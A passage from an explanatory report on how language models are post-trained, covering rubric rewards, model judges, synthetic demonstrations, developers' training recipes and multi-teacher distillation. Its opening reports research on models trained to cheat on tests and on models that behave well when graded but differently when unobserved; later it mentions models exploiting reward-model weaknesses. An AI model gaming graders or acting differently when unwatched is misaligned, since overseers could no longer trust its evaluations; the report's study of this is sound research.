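The test also gave sensible results on models whose aims the researchers knew. When they trained a model to please a particular party, the gap favoured that party on a set of short programming tasks. A version of gpt-oss-120b that another laboratory had trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

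The o3 results come from a single run and from versions that OpenAI never released, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. They don't concern rubrics specifically, but they suggest a limit to what a better rubric can achieve. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model of this kind may do well in every graded situation, including safety tests, and still behave differently when nobody is grading. Correcting its bad behaviour might only teach it more about what the grader rewards.

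### Judgement that people cannot put into words

The note "I acknowledge your father's death. I will take your Thursday meeting" scores 1.0 because it meets both good criteria and contains no invented details, yet hardly anyone would want to receive it. The rubric's author could add "sounds warm", but the judge would then have to decide what counts as warm, so the criterion would be vague, as the task was.

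Tests of model judges show this difficulty. Rao and Callison-Burch had a model apply university chemistry rubrics to students' answers, and it matched the human graders on 78% of 819 decisions. In another test, two model judges marked research reports against experts' criteria. They disagreed on about 14% to 15% of the criteria that required lists or depth, but on 27.9% of those that required critical analysis.

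A single overall score seems to capture something that a sum of criteria misses. Gunjal and colleagues tested two ways of scoring with a rubric. In one, the judge marked each criterion and a formula added up the points. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The second method worked better overall, though the researchers' choice of weights may have hurt the first method's results.

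People can often explain a particular choice even if they can't state a general rule. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used such explanations to build a rubric for rewriting search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained each grade. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, then checked that a model using the criteria agreed with expert grades they had set aside. Training on a mixture of this rubric and an automatic measure of search quality improved results by up to 6.7% over pass-or-fail rewards. Part of that gain probably came from using graded scores of any kind, since the mixed reward distinguished between answers in 44% of groups and the pass-or-fail reward in only 6.5%.

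Checking a rubric against judgements that people made without it also gives a rough measure of what the rubric misses. Jia and colleagues do this when they edit the general instructions from which their system writes criteria, keeping the edits that best match about 2,000 human preferences. The annotators don't have to explain their choices, so the check can reveal that something is missing even when nobody can name it. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with and without rubrics works the same way but uses language models instead of people, so it can find only the faults those models notice.

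## What published training recipes show from 2022 to 2026

Developers' technical reports describe how companies trained widely used models, at a scale few outside researchers can match. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) compare these training recipes and find that their structure changed more in the year to June 2026 than in the previous three years.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in a single pass of SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Meta repeated the cycle several times for Llama 2, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For Llama 3, it dropped reinforcement learning. In each of six rounds, a reward model picked the best of several answers to each prompt, and Meta then trained Llama 3 with SFT and DPO. The Tülu 3 recipe was SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Olmo 3 kept that order and added long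 reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning with checkable rewards the main stage.

The table shows who or what supplied the data. Its 2026 rows draw mainly on the developers' own reports: *Kimi K2.5* (2026) from Moonshot AI, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) from Xiaomi, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from NVIDIA. For Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Lambert and Timbers describe the training stages but not the people who supplied the data, so some cells have a dash.

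| Recipe | Who wrote the demonstrations | What gave the judgements or rewards | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Annotators | Annotators, through a reward model | All |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Annotators, then the model itself | Annotators, through two reward models | All new comparisons |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Annotators and the model itself | Annotators, through a reward model and DPO | Comparisons in all six rounds |
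| Tülu 3 (2024) | Largely language models | Comparisons, then programs | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Mostly DeepSeek's own models | Programs and a model judge | At most a quarter of the final 800,000 demonstrations |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Probably mostly language models | Comparisons, then programs | – |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Moonshot's own models, with some human annotation | Programs and model judges | Not disclosed |
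| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | Xiaomi's own specialist models | Programs and a model judge with rubrics | Not disclosed |
| GLM-5 (2026) | – | Rewards for reasoning, agent tasks and general use | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Not disclosed | Programs and the model itself, with rubrics | "Minimal" for judgements, no figure |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Mostly other developers' models | Programs and model judges | Not disclosed |

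The Olmo 3 entry is inferred from the amount of training data. Olmo 3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, equivalent to more than a billion demonstrations of the length InstructGPT's annotators typically wrote.

### Demonstrations by the million

NVIDIA's report is unusually specific about which models generated its demonstrations. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, generated all 3.5 million competitive programming solutions, and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 generated 3.7 million solutions to mathematics problems. By comparison, InstructGPT's annotators wrote answers to fewer than 13,000 prompts.

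NVIDIA used models for vague tasks too. Its researchers took opening prompts from public collections of real conversations, had GLM-5 write several answers to each, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. GLM-5 then played the user. If the first prompt asked for a condolence note, the simulated user might ask for a version that suits a closer friend. People wrote the original prompts and a list of strategies for the simulated user, such as challenging an assumption, but they didn't write the answers.

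Xiaomi used millions of demonstrations with answers written by its own specialist models. Moonshot's answers came from earlier Kimi models and in-house expert models. Moonshot mentions "human annotation" in this process but does not explain what the annotators did or how much of the data they handled. On its page for running Kimi K2.5, NVIDIA lists the labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

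Lambert dates the change to the arrival of models as capable as GPT-4, because earlier ones, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, weren't reliable enough to write or supervise training data. Models were also cheaper and faster than annotators. Reasoning then made demonstrations much longer. Lambert's figures for three public datasets allow a rough calculation of the average length:

| Dataset | Prompts | Tokens | Tokens per prompt |
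|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million | about 190 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million | about 500 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion | about 8,300 |

An annotator would have to write roughly 6,000 words to match the length of an average OpenThoughts example. Few people would write out their reasoning at that length, and no developer could afford to pay annotators for a million such examples.

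Model collapse is the gradual loss of rare facts and unusual styles in models trained on model-written text. It mostly occurs when one model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output. Developers avoid it by mixing in human text, generating text with several different models, and removing duplicates and poor answers. The risk of collapse is a common objection to training on model-written text, but Lambert considers this worry outdated.

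Synthetic demonstrations also make the human share of a dataset hard to define, because a dataset in which people wrote none of the answers can still depend heavily on annotators' earlier work for another company. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, learned to write its solutions partly from whatever human data OpenAI used, and NVIDIA has no way to count that data.

### Judges that learned from fewer people

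Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek all use programs to grade checkable tasks and language models to judge open-ended ones. Xiaomi's judge compares each answer with a detailed rubric and a reference answer. Moonshot's judges use the company's "internal value criteria" to score qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of a finished document. Moonshot uses several rubrics so that the model can't succeed by exploiting a single one.

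DeepSeek went furthest in this direction with V4. It stopped using reward models that output only a number, which it associates with extensive human annotation. Instead, the model being trained also judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this worked better, using "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". It doesn't say how many annotations it used or compare the judge with one trained on more. A model that judges its own answers may also miss the faults it tends to produce. Someone still had to choose the rubrics, and that choice can affect every answer.

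NVIDIA kept a separate judge for its chat training. As its models became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models, so the researchers built a new judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself and trained it to compare two answers, either for general quality or by stated principles. They still call the procedure RLHF, although a model gives every verdict during reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October, describes a similar recipe with "newly collected preference data" added, but doesn't specify whether people or models supplied the preferences.

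### Training specialists and merging them

Developers found it difficult to train one model on everything at once. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and agent tasks together can improve one ability at the expense of another. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, developers instead train a specialist for each area and then merge the specialists' abilities into one model:

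1. Fine-tune a base model on general demonstrations.
2. Train separate copies of it, each with reinforcement learning in one area. These specialists become the teachers.
3. Have the general model, called the student, answer prompts from every area.
4. Send each answer to the teacher for that area, which calculates the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.
5. Adjust the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

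The teacher writes nothing in the last three steps. Write π for the student and π_T for the teacher. In the simplest version, the training signal for the token y_t is

A_t = log π_T(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁) − log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

A_t is an advantage, as in GRPO. But GRPO, in its basic form, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas here each token has its own. Suppose the student is writing a condolence note about a colleague's father:

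| Text so far | Student's next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I was so" | sad | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| "I was so sad to hear about your" | father | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.46 |
| "I was so sad to hear about your" | mother | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |

Unlike SFT on a single written demonstration, this signal distinguishes a harmless synonym from a serious mistake.

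DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for V4, and this method entirely replaced its earlier mixed reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, instead of only the token the student wrote. This requires more computation but makes training more stable.

### Imitation without human demonstrators

MOPD uses reinforcement learning to train the student to imitate its teachers. The average of A_t over the tokens the student might write is −KL(π ‖ π_T), which is highest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A student that reached this maximum would therefore copy the relevant teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

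Lambert's derivation relates on-policy distillation to training on ordinary demonstrations. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, while on-policy distillation minimises the reverse KL divergence on text the student wrote. As in DAgger, an expert corrects the learner's own attempts, but no human expert could give probabilities for every token in thousands of long answers.

Some developers rely on the teachers alone in this stage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the divergence from the teachers as the entire training objective, and the developers of *Motif 3* (2026), which has seven specialist teachers, turned off all other rewards during merging. Xiaomi's default formula for MiMo-V2-Flash adds a reward for the finished answer:

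A_t = log( π_T / π ) + α × A_reward

where A_reward comes from a checkable reward or a reward model and α sets its weight. This version is only partly imitation.

Judgements still matter because they shape the teachers. NVIDIA, for example, trained its chat teacher with a model judge, and MOPD then passed the teacher's preferences to the student token by token. Any bias in the judge can pass to the student in the same way.

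A developer with the strongest model has no better model to use as a teacher. Lambert describes an alternative called on-policy self-distillation, which the software company Cursor used for its Composer 2.5 model. A judge looks for common mistakes in the model's work and inserts a hint where one occurs. The model with the hint then acts as the teacher for the same model without it. If a condolence note refers to a mother, for example, the hint might be that the prompt never mentions one. The method works only if the judge spots the mistake and the model can already correct it when told.

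### How much merging adds

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining specialist models for mathematics, following instructions and software engineering. Every method started from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A score of 0% means no improvement over that model, and 100% means matching the specialists on average.

| Method | Share of the specialists' gains |
|---|---|
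| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning in one area after another | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| Adding up the specialists' changes in weights | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning in all areas together | 88% |
| MOPD | 94% |

SFT is the most useful comparison for MOPD here because both methods imitate the same teachers. On instruction following, SFT on the teachers' answers slightly outperformed the specialist. On software engineering, where an agent takes many steps, SFT recovered only 65% of the gain, while MOPD recovered 95%. This fits the theory that errors compound when a model learns only from somebody else's attempts. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and the tasks in all three areas were fairly easy to check.

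NVIDIA's results show where MOPD works less well. The company merged its specialists in two rounds, with these results:

| Test | Before merging | After two rounds | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in a computer terminal | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Office and professional tasks (GDPval) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Repairing software | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Very difficult academic questions (HLE) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

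The student surpassed its teacher at terminal tasks, possibly because it also learned from other specialists. On academic questions, it recovered only 17% of the gap. NVIDIA attributes this to new approaches that the reasoning specialist had learned from 40 billion tokens of extra demonstrations. A teacher can only score what the student generates, so it gives little help with an approach that the student almost never uses.

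Ordinary demonstrations partly solved the problem. NVIDIA found that a small amount of SFT on data like the teacher's, before merging, raised the final GDPval score from 35.3 to 46.7, but raised the score on the academic questions by only 0.4 points. For office tasks, the best approach in this test was to train the student on some examples before correcting its own attempts. Meta, OpenAI and DITTO similarly used demonstrations before comparisons.

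There is little evidence that merging helps with vague tasks. In Xiaomi's results for MiMo-V2-Flash, the creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2 during merging, although the score for difficult general prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1. In both cases Xiaomi used an earlier version of the student as the teacher, so the student had no writing specialist to learn from.

### Why popularity is weak evidence

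MOPD spread quickly. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists several models that use it, including MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and *Kimi K3* (2026), a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released in July. Lambert and Timbers, however, describe GLM-5 as trained through successive stages of reinforcement learning, with distillation between stages. They also found no mention of MOPD in the recipe for Kimi K2.5, and they report that Microsoft combined the specialist models for its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, through SFT on the specialists' written reasoning.

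Developers may have adopted MOPD partly for convenience. Lambert and Timbers point out that it lets separate teams build specialists in parallel, which matters to a large company even if the final model is no better. Later work suggests that the compute-intensive training MOPD uses to merge specialists is unnecessary in some cases. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that specialists that share a base model can be combined by direct calculation from a few hundred of their own answers, with higher average accuracy than either source. On the other hand, *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that a modified training procedure recovered 97.0% of the gains of six specialists in text and images, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method.

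A new model's better scores don't show whether a new training method caused the improvement, because developers change many things at once. DeepSeek replaced mixed reinforcement learning with MOPD in V4, but it also changed the architecture and the pretraining data. On a test of short factual questions, the larger V4 base model scored 55.2 before any post-training, compared with 28.3 for the V3.2 base model. Someone who compared only the finished models might credit MOPD with some of that improvement. Controlled comparisons such as Ma and colleagues' are much better evidence, even though they use smaller models.

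### Is human preference data still an advantage?

Lambert writes that synthetic data has "largely won" for demonstrations, while leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat", an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. The published recipes strongly support his claim about demonstrations for routine tasks. They don't show that human writing is useless for tasks at the limit of what models can do. Leike was discussing this kind of task in January 2026 when he suggested that Anthropic could create demonstrations of research taste.

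The claim about preferences is harder to assess. DeepSeek's account of V4 is evidence against it, because DeepSeek has a strong model and reports needing very few human annotations. But DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and NVIDIA release their models' weights, and their practices may differ from those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company that considers its preference data an advantage also has good reason not to describe it, so the lack of a description in a technical report doesn't show whether the company uses a lot of human data or hardly any.

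Lambert adds that the advantage may come more from the prompts a company receives and what users do with its answers than from paid judgements. OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update confirms that the company trained on users' votes in 2025 and shows that such data can do harm. Anthropic's 2022 papers describe in detail its annotators and the replacement of their judgements of harm with written principles, but they are too old to establish how the company trains Claude now. None of the 2026 recipes in the table comes from Google, and Lambert's remark about leading laboratories is not separate evidence about Google. The claim is a plausible account of what companies do, but nobody outside them can tell how much human preferences improve their models.

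### Paying for difficult tasks

Some of the human work has moved from writing answers to preparing tasks. NVIDIA hired data vendors to curate questions so difficult that answering one takes 50 to 100 web searches. Two language models, MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1, then produced the worked solutions. In 2022, an annotator would probably have written both the question and the answer.

For office work, NVIDIA used tasks from AfterQuery, a company that sells training data. Each task is a professional assignment, often with reference files, to produce something such as a spreadsheet or report. The tasks resemble those in OpenAI's GDPval test. A strong language model attempted each task several times, and NVIDIA used those attempts to train its specialist model for office work. Some of what makes a report good is hard to define, so NVIDIA also needed people or a model to judge the quality.

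A training environment is a task with the files, tools and checks an agent needs. It can score any number of attempts by any future model, so buying one is hard to compare with buying a batch of human comparisons. Rubrics written by experts, like those in OpenAI's HealthBench, can also be reused this way, although OpenAI published these as a test and not as training data.

Developers also build many tasks without buying them. Xiaomi's main training set for agents had 320,000 tasks:

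| Kind of agent | Tasks | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 90,000 | Real |
| Programming | 30,000 | Synthetic |
| Web search | 150,000 | Synthetic |
| General tool use | 50,000 | Synthetic |

Only 28% of the tasks began with real prompts. The programming tasks depended on human work that Xiaomi didn't have to commission, because they drew on problems that software developers had reported on GitHub for their own purposes. Xiaomi's software then set up the working environments automatically and succeeded about 70% of the time.

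The reports give no prices or totals for purchased tasks, so they can't show whether spending on human data has risen or fallen. They do show why counting demonstrations and comparisons no longer measures people's contribution. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists. This fits a market in which fewer people write routine answers and more design hard problems, but job openings don't show how companies use the specialists' work.
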